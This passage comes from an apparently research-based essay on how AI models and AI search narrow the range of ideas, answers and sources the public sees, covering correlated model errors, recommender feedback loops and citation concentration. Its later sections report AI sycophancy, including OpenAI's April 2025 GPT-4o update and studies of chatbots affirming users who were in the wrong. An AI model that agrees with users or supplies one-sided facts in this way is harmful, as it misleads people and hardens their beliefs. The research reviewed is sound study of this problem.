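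Retrieval increased the variety of answers more for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for topics about other countries. The increase was larger where the search results were themselves more varied (a correlation of 0.73). Search results from another country might have produced a different ranking of countries.

Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims drew significantly more on the English articles for five countries and significantly more on the local-language articles for none. A reader who asks in English about an uprising in South Korea is therefore more likely to get an account written by English speakers. The researchers did not test whether asking in Korean would fix this.

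The study also included no Claude or full Gemini model, and its newest model is over a year old, so it can't show whether the gap with search has since closed. Its score measures the variety of claims rather than viewpoints, so a thousand details about a singer's career would raise it more than one serious objection to a policy would.

The comparison with search is the hardest part to interpret because many people never look past the top result, so the public may have got much less variety from search than the score of 3,110 suggests. The study does show that the material on the first few pages of search results is more varied than what these models produce, even when 200 people word their requests differently.

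### How alike whole answers are

Jiang and colleagues compared whole answers instead of claims. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a self-help page's motto, and collected 50 answers to each request from each of over 70 models. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents what a text is about, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Identical texts score 1, and texts on unrelated subjects score close to 0.

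For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers to that request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

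These numbers sound high partly because people compare them with the scores for randomly paired answers, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. But most of those pairs were answers to different requests. The current version of the paper describes these lower scores as a reference for the scale, not as a proper baseline.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison. Using responses shared by Jiang and colleagues, they paired answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61 per cent of pairs in the original study. Answering the same request therefore explains some of the similarity, but leaves a good deal unexplained.

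The two groups also disagree about the original paper's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported two visible clusters, a large one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. The rest used many less common images, from pickpockets to glaciers, and did not form a second cluster. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 topics in all, and time was among those with the least varied answers.

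This corrects the description more than it reduces the worry, because if four answers in five mention a river, most users will get a river, even if many of the other answers mention glaciers. The stronger objection is that people have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a human habit. Neither group had human answers to compare with the models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that most of the participants had used a chatbot. In 2025, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared models with people on other creative tasks and found that different models' responses resembled each other much more than different people's did.

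The newer models' answers were no more varied by this measure. Their average similarity was about 0.8, much as in the original study, whereas Wright and colleagues found that diversity was rising. The choice of method explains much of this conflict, since most of the increase disappeared when Wright and colleagues applied a similar embedding method to their own data. Embeddings are good at detecting that two essays share a subject and tone, but poor at detecting facts that appear in only one of them. Answers may therefore have become more detailed while their general shape stayed the same.

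Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording a request, for example by telling the model that it is a poet who avoids clichés, made the answers less similar. The most common idea became less dominant, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. The models can therefore still produce at least some variety, but a user has to ask for it.

### Which ideas drop out

Overall scores cannot show what is missing, which matters more for public debate than how much is missing. Losing a hundred ways to describe renewable energy would do less harm than losing the one argument a policy has overlooked. *Narrowing the Horizon*, a September 2026 study from King's College London, therefore tracked individual topics. It compared eight families of openly available models before and after post-training, the stage that includes preference tuning.

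The researchers wrote 64 versions of a prompt asking for the best or most promising solution to climate change in one sentence, and sampled each version 50 times per model. They extracted the key terms from the answers and sorted them into 48 topics. After post-training, the models mentioned renewable energy far more often, and social and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy less often.

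The study describes renewable energy as up to almost 50 times more likely to appear in the answers of large post-trained models, but this overstates the change because the figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a topic appeared in 10 per cent of answers at first, multiplying its odds by 45 would bring it to about 83 per cent, which is a huge increase but only about eightfold.

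The same pattern appeared in answers about poverty and homelessness. Post-trained models suggested worker retraining and universal basic income more often, and reforms to pensions or landlords' practices less often. People who relied on such answers could debate basic income while rarely hearing about reforms to landlords' practices.

The researchers also tested newer commercial models, using cheap, fast versions that were current in early 2026, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5-Nano. Their answers included nuclear power again and promoted carbon pricing more strongly, but mentioned social and economic alternatives even less. What models leave out can therefore change from one generation to the next.

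The wording of the question may also explain part of the result. Asking for the single best solution in one sentence invites a conventional answer, and renewable energy is a sensible one. A longer answer might have included the missing topics. Models without post-training also tend to ramble, so some of their variety may have little value, even though the researchers filtered out irrelevant terms. Because post-training involves several steps, the comparison can't show how much of the change is due to raters' preferences.

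### When sharing a better tool makes decisions worse

Similar answers do the most harm when they are wrong in the same way. Researchers began studying this problem before chatbots became common. They called it algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a region that grows only one variety of a crop, and by analogy a shared algorithm works well only until something unexpected happens.

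Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall in ordinary conditions, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, who makes mistakes independently of the other firm's evaluator, or buy a ranking produced by an algorithm. If both firms buy the algorithm's ranking, they get the same list, so the firm that chooses second takes the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would have given it an independent ranking of the remaining candidates.

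The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the next candidate on that list. Second, a firm that picks after another must do better when the other firm uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is some algorithm more accurate than they are that each firm is better off using, whatever the other firm does. But both firms would hire better people if neither used it.

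A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. A human evaluator puts the best one first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm does so 59 per cent of the time. (More exactly, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order, by a factor of 0.5 for the human and 0.465 for the algorithm.)

| This firm uses | The other firm uses | Expected value of this firm's hire |
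|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.241 |
| Algorithm | Human | 1.272 |
| Human | Algorithm | 1.230 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 1.233 |

If each firm starts with its own human evaluator, either one gains by switching to the algorithm. The other then does slightly better by switching too, and both end up with 1.233 instead of 1.241. Neither firm can do better by switching back alone.

The loss in this example is less than 1 per cent, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers follow shared advice or act selfishly. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in the markets it models, but leaves the question open for other models.

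Hiring is also an imperfect guide to public debate, because two firms can't employ the same person, while any number of people can hold the same true belief. But like firms, individuals each have an incentive to use the most accurate source, even when this makes the group worse off.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using different companies' models would prevent a monoculture if the models' errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are, using over 350 models and two large sets of multiple-choice questions. To exclude agreement that comes from both models being right, they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

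In one set, which covered 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would give 33 per cent. In the other set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors than weak ones, even after the researchers allowed for company and design.

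A model from Google and one from Writer, a much smaller company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Companies can evidently sell closely related models under different names, so users who consult a second model can't always tell whether its answer is independent of the first.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree often even if they have nothing in common, so Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

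similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On questions with four options, two such models would agree about 81 per cent of the time by chance. If they actually agree on 88 per cent of questions, their similarity is about 0.36, where zero means that they agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option. By this measure, leading models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

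Similarity between models can bias the results when developers use one model to grade another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Part of the reason, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a grader will accept a mistake as correct if it makes the same mistake itself. A developer who checks a new model with an older one may therefore miss the errors they share.

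Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the roughly 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings had been independent. This shows how little variety 20 separate choices of model can provide. It doesn't measure how many applicants were wrongly rejected, because some were presumably poor matches for the job.

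Random guessing is a low bar for judging whether models share errors, because writers of multiple-choice tests include wrong answers that look right, and human test-takers fall for the same ones. Some answer keys are also wrong. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, the test behind both of Kim's question sets, contain errors. Where the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer would count as sharing a mistake. This would make accurate models look especially alike, because faulty questions make up more of their supposed mistakes.

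Still, the pattern appears on other tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and the models agreed on a particular wrong answer more than chance would predict. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, an October 2026 test of 15 models, found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. It attributes many of these errors to questions with a single tempting wrong answer.

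### What a second model is worth

The Colombian test also covered an obvious remedy, asking several models and going with the majority. The majority answer of the 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but majority voting did not always select it, partly because weak models' votes counted as much as strong ones'. A user may not know in advance which model is best. But adding models does little to fix errors that they share. By the formula for correlated judges, 15 models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

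When someone asks just two chatbots, the value of the second answer depends on whether it matches the first. Suppose each chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time on questions with four options. If their errors were independent and they chose among wrong answers at random, an answer that both gave would be wrong only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong they give the same answer in 60 per cent of cases, as in Kim's data. An answer that both give is then wrong about 3.4 per cent of the time. That is lower than the 10 per cent error rate of one chatbot, but more than eight times the rate a user would expect if they assumed the errors were independent.

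Disagreement is more useful. Under the same assumptions, the two chatbots disagree on 12 per cent of questions, and the first one is wrong in 58 per cent of those cases. A user who checks a source that isn't a chatbot whenever the two disagree will catch 7 of the 10 errors the first chatbot makes in every hundred answers.

Comparing chatbots' answers works less well for questions that people argue about. A test question has one right answer, and a wrong answer is at least visible next to a right one. If two chatbots' answers about the minimum wage both leave out cuts in workers' hours, the answers match and the user has no reason to look further.

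## How recommendation and AI search lead many people to the same material

People can only compare the sources they come across, and software increasingly selects those sources. Since the 1990s, shops, video sites and news apps have used recommenders, which are systems that choose items for each user. AI search makes a similar selection and then writes an answer from it. Recommenders have been studied for longer, including in experiments on real people, and many of the same questions arise with AI search.

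### How a recommender learns from its own choices

A typical recommender records what each user has clicked, bought or watched. It uses these records to estimate how much each user would like each item, often from what people with similar records chose, and lists the items with the highest estimates first. Users click mostly on items near the top, and the system uses those clicks to make its next estimates. But a click depends on both how much someone likes an item and where it appeared in the list, and the system can't separate the two using clicks alone.

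*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) analyses a simple model of this process, in which two equally good items can end up with very different audiences. Suppose a news site has two articles about the minimum wage, A and B, and readers choosing for themselves would pick each one half the time. The site recommends whichever article has had more readers. Half of all readers follow the recommendation and the rest choose for themselves. At first the articles are level, so the site recommends one at random. It picks A, and the first reader opens it.

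A now leads, so the next reader opens it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. B has a one in three chance of ever drawing level, and if it does, A and B are again equally likely to end up ahead. A therefore has a five in six chance (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) of ending up with about 75 per cent of the readers. An editor looking at the figures would conclude that readers prefer A by three to one.

The item most readers prefer can also lose. If 70 per cent of readers would choose A over B on their own, A ends up with 85 per cent of all readers in about 73 per cent of cases. In the rest, early luck gives B a lasting lead and A ends up with 35 per cent.

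Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the feedback loop between recommendations and choices for 100 users whose tastes never changed. They compared standard recommenders with an ideal one given exact information about what each user would enjoy. When a system trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike, then gradually less so. When it retrained every round on choices it had already influenced, users' choices became more alike than under the ideal recommender, with no matching gain in enjoyment. The users who benefited least were generally those whose choices were most similar to another user's.

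Companies can partly correct for this. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues gave different weights to the data when retraining, which made users less alike and better off.

### Three measures of variety

Individual variety is the number of different items one person sees. Similarity is how much the items two people see overlap. Researchers often measure it with the Jaccard index, the number of items both people have seen divided by the number that at least one of them has seen. Concentration is how unevenly attention is spread across all the items. A common measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item gets equal attention and close to 1 when one item out of many gets nearly all of it.

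These measures can move in opposite directions, as an example with four readers and four articles shows:

| What the readers read | Articles per reader | Similarity (Jaccard) | Concentration (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reads a different article | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All read A and B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All read A, B, C and D | 4 | 1 | 0 |

If readers who each read one of four articles, A, B, C or D, all switch to reading both A and B, each person reads twice as much as before, but nobody reads C or D any more. If they all read all four instead, their reading is just as similar, but every article still has readers.

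Fleder and Hosanagar simulated 50 customers choosing among 50 products, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. Their recommender suggested what similar customers had bought, but gave less weight to products that were popular with everyone. The average customer bought 1.83 different products, up from 1.67, but sales also became more concentrated overall, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.72 to 0.74. Customers were discovering new products, but often the same ones. Someone who says that recommendations have broadened their taste may therefore be right, even if the public as a whole is choosing from a narrower range.

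The increase in concentration was small, and concentration fell in 17 per cent of runs. Without the lower weight for popular products, the Gini coefficient rose to 0.81 and individual variety fell as well.

### How popularity snowballs

People also copy each other when no recommender is involved. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how much difference this makes. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split into eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

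Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs, judged by how independent listeners chose, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid, and success became more unequal and less predictable. Some of this change may have come from people clicking on whatever was at the top, since the list changed the songs' positions as well as making their popularity more obvious.

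Anyone who saw only one of these worlds would have found that listeners largely agreed about which songs were good, and could easily have taken the agreement as a sign of quality. Comparing it with the other seven worlds showed how much of the agreement was due to luck, but a society in which everyone uses the same charts can't make that comparison.

Popularity should have less influence on which factual claims people believe than on which songs they like, because evidence can count against a popular claim. But evidence only helps if some people look at it instead of relying on the claim's popularity.

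### Evidence that recommenders widen exposure

Whether a recommender narrows attention depends partly on what people would use without it and on how it is designed. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, a list of the five best-selling products raised the Gini coefficient of sales to 0.85, so replacing that list with either of their main recommenders would have spread sales more widely. A system that recommended the product with median sales lowered the coefficient to 0.61.

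Dokyun Lee and Hosanagar later ran a randomised experiment with over a million users of a North American retailer's website. Recommendations increased sales of both niche and popular products, but popular products gained more, so sales became more concentrated. For news, Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen found in a 2018 survey analysis that people who came across news on social media while using it for other purposes used more online news sources than people who did not use social media. The survey can't prove that social media caused the difference, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that feeds generally narrow the range of news sources people use.

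Pariser's filter bubble implies that different groups see different material, whereas convergence means that the whole public sees similar material. Evidence against one can therefore support the other. If left-wing and right-wing readers increasingly see the same articles, for example, filter bubbles are weakening and convergence is growing.

Each camp can also become more uniform while the camps move apart. Chaney and colleagues suggest that echo chambers and a "tyranny of majority" may both arise because recommenders rely too heavily on the patterns they have already found. In their simulation, users became more like both their closest match and users picked at random.

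Errors may be harder to correct when everyone converges on the same views than when people are split into filter bubbles. In a filter bubble, someone outside the group still holds the view it is missing, even if the two sides seldom meet, but when everyone converges there may be nobody left who holds it.

### One answer in place of ten links

People who see the same page of search results open different links. In their simulation, Chaney and colleagues assumed that an item's chance of a click is proportional to 1/n^0.8, where n is its rank, which roughly matches observed behaviour. If a million people each open one of ten results, this means about 280,000 choose the top one and 44,000 the bottom one. When an AI answer appears above the links, many of them instead read a summary of the same few pages. Someone who would have opened one page may now learn what several contain, so each person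 can encounter more variety even as people become more similar to one another.

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* that Google showed AI Overviews for 51.5 per cent of 5,000 representative queries from real users. The overviews appeared for only 8.1 per cent of trending queries but 93.8 per cent of political ones. On sensitive topics, about a third of the overviews took a stance.

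Few people seem to go beyond the summary. A 2025 Pew Research Center study, cited in *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), found that people clicked on ordinary results about half as often when an AI Overview appeared, and clicked on a source inside the overview in only 1 per cent of visits. By contrast, a third of respondents in the Reuters Institute's survey said they consistently follow such links. But many searches are for simple facts that need no further reading, so a low click rate does not show that people fail to check answers on disputed questions.

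People who search for the same thing don't always get the same sources. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews changed more than ordinary results when a query was repeated or slightly reworded. But different sources can produce much the same content. Wright and colleagues found less variety in models' claims than in search results, even when the models could draw on retrieved pages.

### Which sources AI answers cite

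Huang and colleagues sent 11,000 real queries to several systems. Wikipedia was the most cited site in all of them, appearing for 81 per cent of queries in ordinary Google search and 49 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search. Social media accounted for 13.4 per cent of citations in ordinary Google results, 8.5 per cent in AI Overviews and 0.1 per cent in GPT-4o-mini.

The summaries drew even more on Wikipedia, and even less on social media, than the list of citations would suggest. That may make answers more reliable, but it removes many first-hand accounts. A café worker's forum post about her hours falling after a minimum-wage rise is less likely to reach anyone through these summaries.

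Two other audits compared AI answers with ordinary results. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries through six AI systems and through Google and Bing. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) looked at medical questions on Google. The amount of overlap depends heavily on what the researchers counted:

| Audit | What it compared | Overlap |
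|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues, 7,439 queries | Pages in an AI Overview and on Google's first results page, query by query | 18% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?*, 14,443 results | Google's top five results that the AI Overview also cited | 44% |
| Huang and colleagues, 11,000 queries | The 100 most cited sites, AI Overviews and ordinary Google | 68% |
| Huang and colleagues, 11,000 queries | The 100 most cited sites, GPT-4o-mini with search and ordinary Google | 25% |
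| Zhang and colleagues, 55,936 queries | All sites, six AI systems together and Google and Bing together | 38% |

Two lists of about nine pages with an overlap of 18 per cent share nearly three pages. The figures suggest that AI Overviews mostly use the same major sites as ordinary Google but pick different pages from them, whereas OpenAI's system uses largely different sites.

The sources that AI search selects can be better or worse than those in ordinary search results. On medical questions, ordinary results cited academic and government health sites more often, while AI Overviews cited commercial health publishers more often. Grossman and colleagues also found that ordinary Google search favoured popular and institutional websites, while Google's AI systems used more content from sites that Google owns.

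### How concentrated the sources are

The largest of these audits gives some support to the view that AI search widens exposure. Zhang and colleagues found that AI systems cited fewer pages per answer than search engines did (4.3 on average, against 10.3), but spread their citations slightly more evenly across sites over all the queries. Of all the sites that appeared, 37 per cent came up only in AI answers, partly because the audit compared six AI systems with only two search engines. The difference in evenness was statistically significant for just three of the six. Even so, the result counts against the idea that AI search sends everyone to a handful of websites.

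The results for news are less encouraging. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), which covered more than 366,000 citations of all kinds, found that 20 outlets accounted for 67.3 per cent of the news citations by OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9 per cent for Google's and 28.5 per cent for those of Perplexity, an AI search company. By the Gini coefficient, however, Perplexity's citations were more concentrated than Google's (0.77 against 0.69), largely because Perplexity also cited many more outlets that appeared only rarely, which can raise the coefficient.

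*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) compares citations by seven AI systems with visits to news sites, using data on 9,761 outlets and concentration estimates for 77 countries. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which competition regulators use to assess mergers. If the index doubles, the market has half as many effective competitors. Citations were between 1.23 and 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic when measured by outlet, and between 1.11 and 1.79 times when outlets were grouped by owner.

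In the median country with reliable data, traffic is as concentrated as if about six owners of equal size shared it. If concentration rose by the largest owner-level factor, the equivalent number of owners would fall to about three. Carragher and Carley did not measure whether traffic is becoming more concentrated. Because few people click on citations, citations are at best a rough guide to whose reporting shapes the answers.

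These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Zhang and colleagues. Zhang's team covered every kind of site and compared AI citations with the links that search engines display. Carragher and Carley looked only at news and compared citations with the outlets people visit, including those they visit out of habit. AI search could therefore lead people to more obscure websites in general while concentrating their news.

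AI search systems also differ in which sites they cite most. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that Google's AI search and xAI's Grok shared eight of their ten most cited sites, but that most platforms cited many sites that others rarely or never used. Chinese platforms seldom cited the English-language sites in the comparison. Huang and colleagues warn of "answer bubbles", in which people get different information depending on which product they use. These would divide the public by product instead of by political views. Such a division is better for correcting errors than everyone getting the same information, provided that people sometimes compare the answers they get.

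These audits count only the sources a system displays. In Zhang's data, 82 per cent of Grok's answers and 38 per cent of Gemini's cited no website, so their sources are unknown.

### When people ask a chatbot what to choose

People also ask chatbots to recommend a book, a restaurant or an expert. Wright and colleagues cite several studies that found little variety in such recommendations. A chatbot that knows nothing about the user and doesn't search the web resembles the simplest recommender in Chaney's simulation, which ranked items by popularity and gave everyone the same list. Of the systems tested, it increased the similarity between randomly chosen users the most. A chatbot that remembers a user's tastes could avoid this, but it might make people with similar tastes more alike.

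When a chatbot searches the web, its answer depends on what others have written about the options. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which AI search engines, unlike Google, favoured independent sources over companies' own pages. The paper does not test whether this improves people's choices, but buyers have good reason to prefer a reviewer to an advertisement. However, there may be few reviewers. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that different AI systems relied on the same small set of review sites and discussion threads for little-known products and companies. A mistake in one of these sources could appear in several chatbots' answers.

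## What happens when an AI system agrees with its user

A chatbot's answer depends on what the user types as well as on its training and sources. A café owner who expects a higher minimum wage to reduce employment may read that his worry is well founded, while a waitress who calls such warnings scaremongering may read that she has a point. This sycophancy seems to counteract convergence because it makes answers less alike, but neither user has met an objection, and people correct many of their mistakes only because somebody objects.

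### Why models learn to agree

Preference tuning is part of the reason AI systems agree with their users. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters can favour an answer that agrees with the user even when it is no more truthful than the alternative.

Under the tuning formula given earlier, a small preference among raters can make a model much more likely to agree with its user. Suppose a model is equally likely to agree or disagree before tuning, and raters' liking for agreement adds 0.2 to the reward for agreeing. If the penalty β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, and the model agrees 88 per cent of the time after tuning.

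Raters may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest that a model may treat a user's guess as a request for supporting examples, or may favour replies that are consistent with the conversation so far. Nobody has yet worked out how much each cause contributes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the problem arose in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its chat models by scoring their answers on several reward signals, such as whether the answers are correct, safe and popular with users. For an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main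 signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

The problem had got through OpenAI's checks. The model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went with the users' judgment. User approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy because a sycophantic model pleases its users.

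OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so one training decision could make an enormous number of conversations more agreeable at once. That mistake was blatant and lasted only days. Milder agreement is harder to notice, and some people want it. According to Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel*, OpenAI announced in summer 2025 that GPT-5 would replace GPT-4o, then reversed the decision a day later after users complained that the new model was cold. They may have missed GPT-4o's warmth more than its agreement, but a company can't easily separate the two by watching its customers' reactions.

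A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations could make sycophancy worse, because the model can agree with views that the user has not mentioned in the current conversation. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

### How often models agree

*Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which five chatbots were sent 333 opinions, adapted from tweets, about climate change, feminism, abortion and atheism. On average, the chatbots agreed 3.02 times as often as they disagreed, with a range from 1.63 to 6.22. Those models are now obsolete. The test also could not separate sycophancy from the models' own leanings, because a chatbot that agrees that climate change is a serious threat might say so to any user.

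*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports results for GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model. In one set of questions, the user stated a view before asking for the model's answer, and the model agreed with the user 71.7 per cent of the time. If the stated views were evenly split, a model that ignored them would agree about half the time. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed a different answer to factual questions that people often get wrong. The model's accuracy under this pressure was 59.6 per cent.

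An AI system that gives way to its user is sometimes correcting its own mistake. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, in which models changed their answers to suit the user in 58.2 per cent of cases on medical and mathematical questions. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent of cases. In the other changes, the user's objection led them from a wrong answer to the right one.

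People also ask chatbots to judge their behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time on average.

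The paper's main figure is that models affirm users' actions 49 per cent more often than people do. This is apparently a difference in percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero. The rates for the study's other questions leave out answers that took no clear side, and the typical model took a clear side on only about 885 of the 3,027 general requests for advice. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were well behind the best ones available when the paper came out.

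### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of the disputes where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds talking with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

People who read a reply that agreed with them felt more in the right, by 1.04 to 2.04 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.49 to 1.45 points. Both effects were smallest for the real conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but did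 not weaken its influence.

These figures probably overstate the effect of sycophancy, because the alternative reply criticised the participant's behaviour. Part of the gap may come from that criticism making people less sure of themselves. The study had no neutral condition because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so some people who grew more confident may have had good reason to.

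*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a better comparison for political opinions. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their view, some with one instructed to question it, and some with one given no instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

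*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research that had not been peer reviewed as of January 2026. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the disagreeable ones were highly biased.

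The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated two parts of chatbot sycophancy: one-sided facts and validation. Some versions of the chatbot gave facts on one side of the question, and others only validated or disagreed with the user. The one-sided facts drove the change in people's attitudes, while the validation drove their enjoyment. A developer who removed every compliment could therefore still leave in the one-sided facts that change attitudes.

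Naveed and Fain found less of an effect when they had 200 people discuss content moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of a chatbot, which ranged from one told to put accuracy first to one told to agree. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions, though people who used the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who used the default. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

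### Growing surer without learning anything

One-sided facts can mislead even a perfectly rational person who doesn't know they are one-sided. Batista and Griffiths show this with a simple model. Suppose everyone starts out 60 per cent sure that a higher minimum wage will cost jobs. Sixty per cent put that view to a chatbot, and the other 40 per cent put the opposite view. The chatbot gives each person examples that fit the view they stated, and each person assumes the examples are a fair sample.

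After enough examples, 60 per cent of people are almost certain that the rise will cost jobs and 40 per cent are almost certain that it won't. This happens whichever view is true. In symbols, if p(h) is the belief in a hypothesis h before an example d arrives, then averaged over all the users:

average of p(h | d) = p(h)

Across the group, the examples occur exactly as often as people already expected, so people learn nothing from them. If the examples were drawn fairly from the world, everyone would gradually move towards the truth. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a related model in which each round of agreement encourages the user to propose a bolder version of the idea, so that even an ideal reasoner can spiral into a false belief.

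Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, though a natural guess is "numbers that go up by two". A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then gave more examples, and participants stated a guess and their confidence in it three times in all.

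| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
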